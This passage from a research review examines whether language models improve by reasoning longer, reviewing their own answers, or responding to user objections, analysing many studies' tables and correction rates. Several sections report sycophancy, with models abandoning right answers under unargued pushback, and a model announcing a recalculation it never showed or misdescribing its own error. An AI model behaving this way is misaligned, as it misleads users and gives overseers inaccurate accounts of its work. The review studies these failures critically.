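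In one smaller test in the preprint, Yang and colleagues did suggest wrong answers to the models, by adding a sentence such as "The correct answer seems to be B" to mathematics questions. The accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 39% to 8% on quick answers and from 62% to 40% on slow ones. Written reasoning reduced the loss, but the model's score still fell by about a third, even though it could have checked the suggestion.

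### Harder errors and lucky guesses

The largest Qwen 2.5 got 20.5% of the questions wrong at first, and the smallest got 46.1% wrong. The larger model's remaining errors were probably harder, and this selection effect can hide real progress, as an invented example shows:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Easier questions missed at first | 300 | 50 |
| Of these, corrected | 120 (40%) | 30 (60%) |
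| Hard questions missed at first | 150 | 150 |
| Of these, corrected | 15 (10%) | 30 (20%) |
| Overall correction rate | 30% | 30% |

The large model corrects both kinds of error at a higher rate, yet the overall correction rates are identical. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) also attributes a stronger model's lower correction rate (16.7%, compared with 26.8%) to deeper errors, but that model made only 30 errors.

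Multiple-choice questions also inflate correction rates, because a model that guesses at random among four options on both attempts will correct a quarter of its errors on average. The correction rates of 30% to 40% are therefore less impressive than they look, and QwQ's lead over the other models is proportionally larger after subtracting chance.

Guessing can also produce much of the fall in the overthinking rate. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest afresh each time. Its accuracy stays the same on average, so it must spoil as many answers as it repairs:

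a · o = (1 − a) · ¼, and so o = (1 − a) / (4a)

Guessing alone would give an overthinking rate of 21% for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model and 6% for the largest, compared with measured rates of 32.8% and 6.8%. For the smallest and largest Llama models, it would give 46% and 6%, compared with measured rates of 52.6% and 7.2%. More of a small model's correct quick answers are lucky guesses, which it may get wrong the second time, so much of its apparent lack of prudence may be ordinary ignorance. The calculation is rough because real models do not guess evenly among the options. A model that favours the same wrong option both times will change fewer answers from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, than the calculation predicts.

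The smallest Qwen 2.5 still spoiled clearly more answers than guessing would explain. In some of these cases, it may never have chosen an option. Another model, GLM-4-Plus, graded the slow answers and could mark them "uncertain" if the final answer was missing or unclear. On 895 questions about moral scenarios, the smallest Llama scored 30% with the fast prompt and 19% with the slow one, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Wei and colleagues noticed in 2022 that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer.

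### Does the quick answer measure knowledge?

Yang and colleagues use quick accuracy to measure knowledge and the gain from the slow prompt to measure reasoning. From these measures, they conclude that scale improves knowledge more than reasoning. But a model can also calculate within a forward pass, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. On MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, which require little factual knowledge, Llama's quick accuracy rose from 28% with 1 billion parameters to 78% with 70 billion. The larger model probably worked out more of the answers in a single pass, although it may also have remembered some, because MMLU has been public since 2020.

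To support their division, Yang and colleagues compared the models' internal states under the two prompts. The states were similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones, so the researchers place knowledge in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher. However, the higher layers also prepare the next token, which is a single letter under one prompt and the start of an essay under the other. Their states would therefore probably diverge even without any reasoning.

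The fast prompt probably kept written reasoning out of the quick answers. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models that had been told not to write out their reasoning. The models did so anyway least often on yes-or-no questions, more often on multiple choice and most often on open questions. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned in 99.9% of its answers to open questions. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the same questions with a list of options, models were much better at giving only the answer. Yang and colleagues used multiple choice and compared each quick reply directly with the correct letter, so a reply with added reasoning would probably have counted as wrong.

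All this weakens the claim that scale mainly adds knowledge, but not the findings that larger models give better quick answers and that their long answers are rarely worse than their quick ones.

### When large models wrote too much

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a case in which long answers hurt large models more than small ones. Hakim tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Large models did better on 715 of the problems. On 115 (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by more than 5 points.

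Hakim then ran seven models on these 115 problems with three prompts. The first set no length limit. The brief prompt asked for a solution in under 50 words for mathematics problems, and for at most one sentence of explanation for the other problems. The direct prompt asked for only the answer.

| | Small models right | Large models right | Median length, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 84.4% | 40.2% | 197 tokens |
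| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 78 tokens |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 57 tokens |

The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points and cut their gap with the small models by two thirds. The large models did slightly worse when they gave only the answer, so Hakim concludes that they needed some reasoning but wrote too much of it. On GSM8K, a 13.1-point lead for the small models became a 7.7-point lead for the large ones. On the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, a 27.3-point lead for the small models became a 15.9-point lead for the large ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the gap grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

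The reversals depend on only 13 problems from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU. Hakim also chose all 115 problems because large models had done badly on them with the ordinary prompt. Some of those failures were due to chance, so any new prompt would have reduced them, as in Saxena and colleagues' comparisons of models that read images. The size groups are also unclear. Hakim counts 11 models with at least 70 billion parameters, but the paper lists only four, and two of the "large" models in the second experiment have 32 and 67 billion.

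The errors may have causes other than over-elaboration. Answers were limited to 512 tokens, and a program marked a response wrong if it could not find a final answer in it. The brief prompt told models how to present their answers, so it may have helped the program find them as well as helping the reasoning. The program was right on 98.5% of 200 checked responses, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole effect. But Hakim also found that large models' answers to these problems were 59% longer than small models' and had slightly fewer reasoning steps, 9.1 against 10.5, so the extra text did not come from additional steps.

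The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues measured overthinking across a whole benchmark and found that it becomes rarer as models get larger. The largest Qwen 2.5, which Hakim also tested, still spoiled 5.4% of all its answers when it wrote at length. Hakim tested only the 7.7% of problems on which large models had failed. A 26-point improvement on those problems adds about 2 points to a large model's total score, and short answers might lose more points than that on the rest.

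The two studies disagree about small models. In Yang and colleagues' results, the smallest Qwen and Gemma models lost accuracy when they wrote more, while Hakim's small models scored 15 points higher with no length limit than when they gave only the answer. The choice of problems could explain this difference too, because Hakim selected problems on which small models had done well without a limit. Running all three prompts on all 1,485 problems would show whether large models lose more accuracy than small ones by writing at length.

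## Models asked to review their own answers

When Yang and colleagues compared quick and slow answers, the models wrote their slow answers without seeing the quick ones. Other researchers have shown models their own answers and asked them to look for mistakes. In the strict form of this test, nobody tells the model whether its answer was right, and it has no calculator or search engine, so any improvement counts as self-correction.

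### How the early gains disappeared

By 2023, several groups had reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of these experiments and found that the gains had depended on access to the correct answers.

Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in front of it, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K, from CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and from HotpotQA (questions that require several facts). In the earlier experiments, the researchers had compared each answer with the key and stopped as soon as it was right. Huang and colleagues ran the test with this rule and without it:

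| | First answer | With the stopping rule | Without it, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49% | 59% | 43% |

With the stopping rule, a model never revises a right answer, so its overthinking rate is zero and its score cannot fall. Even random guessing would raise the score. If GPT-3.5 had picked an untried option at random on each retry, it would have corrected half its wrong answers on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, within two retries. Its score would have risen from 75.8% to 87.9%, only slightly below the measured 89.7%.

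Without the rule, the models had to decide for themselves which answers to keep, and they did this badly. GPT-3.5 kept its answer to three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. GPT-4 answered at most 200 questions from each set, so some of its smaller losses amount to a few questions. The wording of the review prompt also affected the scores. After one round, Llama 2's score on GSM8K fell from 62% to 43.5% with one wording and to 58% with another. None of the three wordings that Huang and colleagues tried on it raised the score.

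In one of its successful corrections, GPT-3.5 misidentified its original mistake. In the question, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, so it allowed for them twice and answered $18. After its review it gave the right answer, $24, but wrote that its mistake had been to assume 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is the figure given in the question.

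Huang and colleagues found two more flaws in the earlier comparisons. The first is that a model that reviews its work writes several responses, so a fair comparison is with a model that writes the same number of independent answers and takes a majority vote. On GSM8K, copies of ChatGPT that debated one another scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The second flaw was in a writing task that required the model to use 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not make clear that all of them had to appear, and the missing ones were then pointed out during the review. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and a review lowered this to 75.1%.

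In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024), GPT-3.5 wrote four independent answers to each question, criticised each one, and then gave a final answer. The criticism improved its answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but lowered its accuracy on HotpotQA from about 81% to 76%. It helped most when most of the four answers were wrong, partly because the model then had more errors to fix and fewer right answers to lose. Difficulty also mattered. When the model wrote ten answers per question, criticism stopped helping on easy questions once 20% of the answers were right, but on hard questions it helped until about 50% were right.

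### People and models with the same task

None of these experiments shows how well people would do. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and models the same instructions. Everyone answered once, then saw an earlier answer and could keep or change it. There were three tasks:

- *Film ratings.* Read a film review and guess the rating, from 1 to 10, that its writer gave. The score is the average squared error, so lower is better.
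- *Mathematical rationales.* Read a problem and an answer to it, which may be wrong, and pick the one of four lines of reasoning that leads to that answer.
- *Order of events.* Read a description of some events and answer a question about their timing.

The human participants were crowd workers without special expertise, about 10 to 15 for each task.

| First score → second score | Film ratings (error) | Rationales | Order of events |
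|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

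All five models got worse at rating films, and their scores on the other tasks hardly changed. People improved on all three tasks. On two of them, they had more room to improve because they started behind the models, but on the rationales they started level with Claude and gained five points while Claude lost one.

Tao and colleagues also tested two newer models on the rationales. Over five runs, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. On 709 questions, that is about three and eight fewer correct answers, respectively. GPT-5-mini had only about 23 wrong answers to correct.

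The prompt made self-correction harder than it needed to be. It presented the model's own answer as the work of "another annotator" and asked the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues instead told the models to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less often and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some. The reply format also put the answer first, followed by a comment of one or two sentences. A model that doesn't think before it replies therefore had to choose its second answer without first writing out any reasoning, while people could think before they filled in the form.

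### Can a second look help without new information?

Tao and colleagues explain the models' failure with information theory. They ran each model ten times and estimated the probability of the right answer before revision (p₁) and after it (p₂). The gain in bits is

ΔI = log₂(p₂ / p₁)

If a model is right in five runs out of ten at first and in eight after revising, the gain is log₂ 1.6, or about 0.7 bits. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this is accuracy on another scale and not separate evidence. They argue that a model's first answer comes from the model itself, so rereading it gives the model no new information about the right answer. They conclude that revision cannot reduce uncertainty without outside information.

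Revising an answer can help a model even without outside information, because it gives the model more computation. Someone who glances at 2,021 may say it is prime, then find after a few minutes of division that it is 43 × 47. They needed no new information, only time to work it out. A language model gains that time by writing more tokens. If revision could not help without outside information, a chain of thought could not help either, because its steps also come from the question and the model alone.

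The human results also count against the explanation. People had no outside information when they revised their own answers, yet Tao and colleagues report that they made revisions less often than the models did and that more of their revisions were improvements. Some people in the second round revised someone else's answer, so a second opinion may account for part of the rise in the human scores.

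The results fit better with the weaker claim that a review fails when it repeats the same judgement with the same biases. The models did worst at guessing film ratings, a task that involves little they could calculate or check. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a theoretical analysis, starts from the opposite assumption to Tao and colleagues. It assumes that reflection on a failed attempt supplies information about the error, which shifts later attempts towards other solutions. Whether a real model's reflection does this depends on how well the model can check its work.

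Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, included a task that is easy to check. A SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and a solution is a set of true and false values that satisfies all of them. Finding one can take a long search, but anyone can check a proposed solution by going down the list. The models answered, then saw the problem and their answer again and gave a second one. From the shares of answers that changed, one can work out the correction and overthinking rates:

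| SAT problems | First answer | After review | Correction rate | Overthinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 58% | under 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Mistral kept 94% of its right answers and corrected half of the wrong ones, so it did not simply try again. An independent second attempt would have been right about as often as the first and would have lost many of the right answers. Stav and colleagues did not compare the review with a fresh attempt of the same length, so it may have worked because the model checked its solution or because it reasoned for longer the second time. Either way, the models improved without outside information.

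Their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, look more like guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11.0% to 13.5% on the multiple-choice part, but it changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score rose only because it had so many wrong answers to replace. On another benchmark's subtasks, the average gain from a review was larger where answers were easier to check (correlation 0.65), although other language models rated how easy they were.

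### Revising an answer and starting again

If reviewing an answer helps, a model should do better after reading its first answer than when it answers again from scratch. Tao and colleagues made this comparison ten times for each model and task. On the film ratings, all five models did worse when they revised. On the rationales, revision made no significant difference for four models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored two points lower with it. On the order of events, Claude scored 54.8% when it revised and 53.0% when it started again. Tao and colleagues write that revision never produced a significant improvement, but their table marks this difference as significant. The improvement is small, but their explanation rules it out.

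The models had some ability to detect their errors. On the rationales, they revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but they gained almost nothing because they so often replaced one wrong answer with another. Tao and colleagues confirmed this by telling the models which answers were wrong. A model that dropped its old answer and picked one of the other three at random would be right 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 41%, Claude 37% and GPT-4o 33%. Mistral and Llama scored only 17%, evidently because they sometimes kept an answer they had been told was wrong.

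An earlier answer can also hold back reasoning models, even though they have more room to think. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. A model either attempted each problem several times independently and took the majority answer, or revised its solution up to seven times. More attempts helped in both cases, but independent attempts helped more. When revising, models told only "Please re-answer" did better than those told to find problems with their previous response.

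Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for why revision lagged, and their results favor the one that models explore less once they have seen a solution. When revising, the models wrote much shorter chains of thought, and their solutions resembled one another more closely than independent ones did. For example, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth attempts at a problem whose answer is 735 used almost the same argument and both arrived at 147. The vote was not the main reason, because revision still lagged when the researchers let the successive versions vote too. The longer prompt was not the main reason either, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of each programming problem and 62.2% without it.

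An earlier answer can therefore do harm by anchoring the model, which is a separate problem from lacking information. But in *ReAPO* (2026), when the model was told that it had failed, its retries found more solutions than independent attempts did, except when it had only a handful of attempts. Feedback about what is wrong helps far more. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which leading models gained little from reviewing their own work but came close to a perfect score with targeted feedback.

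### Writing new trick questions

Unlike most of the tasks so far, a request for a new trick question has many right answers. In *Illusions of reflection*, eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, four at a time. A valid item had to be clear, have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, require little mathematics, and not copy a published test item. The models invented the items in half of the 64 sessions and looked for existing trick questions that were not part of the test in the other half. Three of the models also judged the results, and an item failed if any of them found a fault.

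At first, 23% of the items passed. The models then explained why each rejected item might have failed, wrote advice to themselves and tried again, which raised the share to 44%. The share could not fall, because the models replaced only the items that the judges had rejected. The judges' verdicts therefore gave the models some outside information, much like the stopping rule that Huang and colleagues criticised.

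Of the 567 retries that failed, 85% broke the same kind of rule as before. That is only 10 percentage points above the 75% expected if the failed retries had been distributed at random over the same mix of violations, because a few kinds accounted for most failures. The 85% also excludes the retries that succeeded. In one session, o4-mini proposed the puzzle about lily pads that double every day, on the grounds that it was not part of the test, although it is one of Frederick's three original questions. After the item failed, o4-mini submitted it again with the same justification.

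The pass rates allow a rough comparison between revision and a fresh attempt. The share of failed items that a retry repaired is

(0.441 − 0.230) / (1 − 0.230) = 27%

which is little more than the 23% of items that passed the first time. The two kinds of session differ, however. When the models had to invent items, 17% passed at first and retries repaired 13% of the failures. When they could look for existing puzzles, 29% passed at first and retries repaired 44%. So reflection seems to have added nothing to invention, but may have helped the models choose a different puzzle. Even there, the advice may not deserve the credit. When the researchers simply asked for replacements, with no advice at all, the models did about as well as with two of the three kinds of advice. The reasoning models improved no more than the others.

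### Do stronger models correct fewer of their errors?

Li found that a stronger model corrected a smaller share of its errors than two weaker models did, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. The experiment used 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Each model reviewed only the solutions it had got wrong, without a hint about where the mistake was. The storage argument implies a result similar to Li's for larger models.

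| | First answers right | Errors | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22–37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20–34% |

DeepSeek corrected five of its 30 errors, and three more corrections would have matched GPT-3.5's rate of 26.8%. A model with a true rate of 26.8% would correct five or fewer of 30 errors about 15% of the time, so chance alone could easily have produced the paradox.

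The evidence for the gap is stronger when the models had up to three rounds. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors, Claude 61% and DeepSeek 20%, and DeepSeek's interval no longer overlaps with the others. But these are the best rates over several rounds, so they partly measure whether a model ever reaches the right answer. The selection effect also applies, because DeepSeek had already solved most of the problems that the other two still had to correct.

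Li argues that stronger models make "deeper" errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from misreading the problem or from faulty logic. However, the models classified their own errors, and a model that misunderstands a problem may also misjudge what went wrong.

A separate test asked the models whether their wrong solutions were correct. Claude recognised only 10% of them as wrong but corrected 29%, so it must have repaired many errors by solving the problem again without first noticing a mistake. GPT-3.5 recognised 82%. However, Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. For the same reason, the experiment gives no overthinking rates and does not show which model would gain most from reviewing all its answers.

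On the SAT problems, the pattern in correction rates was reversed. Mistral had the lowest first score and the lowest correction rate, although its errors were probably the easiest to fix. The apparent paradox is therefore not a general rule about strong models. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides parameter count.

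### Repaired formatting that passes for correction

As in Hakim's experiment, a program usually marks a reply wrong if it can't find a final answer in it. If a model runs out of tokens before it states its answer and then states it on the second attempt, its score rises even though it has not changed its mind. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated such cases from real corrections:

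change in score = net gain among replies readable both times + right answers that became readable − right answers that became unreadable

The tests used Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and a Gemma 4 model with 12 billion. On MMLU, reviewing its own answers appeared to raise the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 14.5 points. Of these, 13.8 points came from answers that had become readable and 0.7 from changed answers.

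The same problem can make a review look harmful. An early set of prompts often led to cut-off replies, and with those prompts a review seemed to lower the 4-billion-parameter Qwen's GSM8K score by 6.8 points. With better prompts, a review seemed to raise the score by one point. Formatting accounted for nearly all of the change both times. It could also explain some of the losses in the 2023 experiments, although Huang and colleagues had added instructions about answer format.

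A model might have really changed its mind even when a reply was unreadable. To check this, Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning the models had written and forced them to end it with an answer in a fixed format. In the six cases where at least 8% of the first answers had been unreadable, this removed a median of 71% of the difference between the apparent effect and the change among readable answers. (The paper counts eight such cases, but its table contains six.) The 9-billion-parameter Qwen's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. The rest may be real correction, or the forced ending may have helped the model.

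In the Qwen3.5 results, the two smallest models (0.8 and 2 billion parameters) changed between 4% and 20% of their readable answers on GSM8K, MMLU and a set of school science questions. They lost 2 to 5 points of accuracy in five of the six cases. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters changed at most 3% of their answers on the same tasks, and their accuracy changed by at most a point. The 4-billion-parameter model changed none of its readable answers on MMLU, so it corrected no errors there. Yang and colleagues also found that larger models change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but in their experiment a fresh attempt corrected about a third of the wrong answers.

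Unlike the smaller Qwen models, the larger ones did not make their answers worse, but they did not correct them either. The prompt may partly explain this, because it told them to keep the answer if it needed no repair. They could revise when the task suited it. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, the 4-billion-parameter model changed 11% of its answers and gained three points. There was only one model at each of the four sizes, so the pattern may also reflect something other than size.

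Chen and colleagues ran a smaller test on two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. A review seemed to raise their scores by 8 to 27.5 points, but the net gain among readable answers was zero on every task. Between 22% and 49% of their first answers had been unreadable, so this result leaves out many of the questions. Stav and colleagues' tables list answers only as right or wrong, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement on the SAT problems also came from formatting.

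## Corrections that come from users and from test results

A model that reviews its own work has to decide by itself whether anything is wrong. In everyday use it often gets outside help, such as a user's objection to an answer or a test that shows a program fails. Test results are usually reliable, but users can be mistaken, so a model that accepts every objection will abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

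### "Are you sure?"

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, had ten models answer classification questions, challenged each answer, and recorded whether the model changed it. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 points. None of the challenges gave an argument, but their wording made a large difference. Accuracy fell by 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

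GPT-4 changed 10% of its right answers and Claude 1.3 changed 60%. All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but Laban and colleagues counted switches from one wrong answer to another, so the rates for wrong answers are not correction rates. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 changed a slightly smaller share of its right answers than the 7-billion version (59% against 66%) but lost more accuracy, partly because it had more right answers to lose.

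Later studies counted repairs separately. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a small Qwen model and a small Llama model abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under pressure, and repaired 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. The abandonment and repair rates are not directly comparable, because a model can leave a right answer for any of many wrong ones but can repair a wrong answer only by switching to the right one. *Not One Belief* (2026), which used questions with short factual answers, found that empty challenges led models to abandon right answers but not to repair wrong ones.

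Reasoning models also change their answers when challenged. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, depending on the model, and a false assertion changed between 15% and 34%. OpenAI's o3 abandoned a correct judgement and accepted a false claim in 18% of trials.

### Room to reconsider

Laban and colleagues limited replies to 200 tokens. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested whether such limits affect the result. Four open models first chose one of four options without writing any reasoning. After the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" they wrote a reply of limited length and chose again. Lee read both choices from the probabilities of the letters A to D, so a badly formatted reply could not pass for a changed answer. The results on MMLU were:

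| Model and parameters | Longest reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 96 tokens | 3.9% | 3.3% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
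| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |

With short replies, the larger Qwen models changed more answers, both right and wrong. With long replies, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models behaved almost identically, and the 8-billion model gained less only because it started with more right answers.

The user's challenge may not have caused these gains. The models made their first choice immediately and their second after up to 1,024 tokens of text, and Lee did not test a long reply without a challenge. Yang and colleagues' comparison of quick and slow answers, which involved no user, gave rates similar to Lee's for Qwen 2.5.

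Rearranging the earlier formula for a second attempt shows that a challenge raises accuracy only when the share of right first answers, a, is low enough:

a < c / (c + o)

On a set of school science questions, OLMo 2 corrected 36.8% of its wrong answers (c) and changed 12.8% of its right ones (o). At those rates, its accuracy could rise only if it started below 74.2%. It started at 76.6% and fell by 1.2 points, although a loss that small could be due to chance.

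### When is a changed answer a correction?

Whether a model changes its answer after an objection does not by itself show whether it reflected. It may change the answer because it worked the problem out again or because it went along with the user, and it may keep the answer because it checked it or because it ignored the objection. To tell these cases apart, an experiment has to vary whether the first answer was right, whether the objection contains evidence, and how long the model's reply can be. It also needs a control conversation in which the user asks again without objecting.

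Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, built such a control for eleven commercial models by replaying each conversation with and without the objection and keeping everything else the same. The control matters because some models can change their answers just because they are asked again. On longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this up to 26% of the time.

In the arithmetic problems, a model had to follow two counters through many rounds of a program and say whether one of them ended above a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its control replies, but in 70% to 91% of its replies to four of the six politely worded objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with calculations reached the correct answer. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Sonnet gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones.

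Haiku did the reverse and gave up right answers more often, by 16.5 points. When it showed no work under pressure, it changed its answer 98% of the time. In one conversation, Haiku announced a recalculation, showed none and gave a new, wrong value. Both models changed many answers, but only Sonnet's changes look like reflection in the weak sense.

How often a model changes its answer also depends on how the user objects. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. Huang and Zhang ranked ten models on each kind of objection and found almost no relation between the two rankings. A ranking based on a single sycophancy score may therefore not hold when the objection is worded differently.

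Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) varied the evidence instead in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model was right, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When a model was wrong, it received a reference note supporting the right answer. For example, one model attributed a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then changed its answer to Max Bruch after receiving a note about Bruch's concerto. The researchers also presented the same notes as the user's opinion, beginning with "I think".

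| | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected with a note | Corrected when the note was the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 resisted pressure far better than the other models but accepted evidence only slightly less often. Training a model to resist pressure can make it less likely to accept evidence. After such training, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 abandoned on a set of fact-checking questions fell by 33 points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, by at least 49 points. Accepting a note is also easier than finding a mistake, because many of the notes nearly stated the answer.

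Lee found a similar trade-off when changing the internal signals of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to make it keep its answers. In a version of the test without written replies, the model stopped abandoning right answers, but its correction rate also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. If a model has no room to reason, the same tendency to switch answers may produce both its corrections and its mistakes.

### Do larger models withstand false corrections?

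*Not One Belief* cites two early studies that found sycophancy increased with model size. In most of the more recent comparisons, larger models were less sycophantic. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that sycophancy was up to 81.4% lower in larger models of the same family, and up to 21.6% lower in reasoning models.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separated two reasons why a model might hold out. It may have favoured the truth strongly to begin with, or the false claim may have had little effect on it. They gave 56 open models, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, a choice between a right and a wrong answer, and measured the margin

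S = ln P(right) − ln P(wrong)

A model abandons a right answer when a false claim lowers S by more than its starting value. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and another gives it 95%, so that S is 1.4 for the first and 2.9 for the second. A claim that lowers S by 2 in both models reduces these probabilities to 35% and 72%. Only the first model abandons the right answer, although neither has examined the claim.

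Size was the main factor in how often models gave way to false claims, but its effect depended on post-training. Among models not post-trained to follow instructions, larger ones had wider margins, but false claims also moved them slightly more. Among models with this training, margins widened faster with size, and false claims moved larger models less. The training often made small models less robust and usually made large ones more robust. A large model may therefore resist a false claim simply because it was surer of the answer. This fits the finding in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) that models give way more often when their original answer was wrong.

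De Marez and colleagues tested only questions that the models had answered correctly, so they could not measure how often a user's suggestion repairs a wrong answer. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measured both repairs and losses. They put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models, asking each question alone, with a true suggestion from a user, and with a false one. Averaged over models and subjects, the models missed 19.5% of the questions they otherwise got right when the suggestion was false, and correctly answered 52.8% of the questions they otherwise missed when it was true.

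Larger models resisted false suggestions better, with most of the improvement between 1 and 10 billion parameters. In most families, they also accepted true suggestions more often. But when a model had been wrong on its own and the user suggested another wrong answer, it found the right one only about 10% of the time, with no consistent trend by size. Seo and colleagues conclude that bigger models are better at resisting errors than at recovering from their own. But the test gave the models little chance to recover, because they never saw their earlier answers and had to reply with a word or phrase, without reasoning.

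### Repairing a failed program

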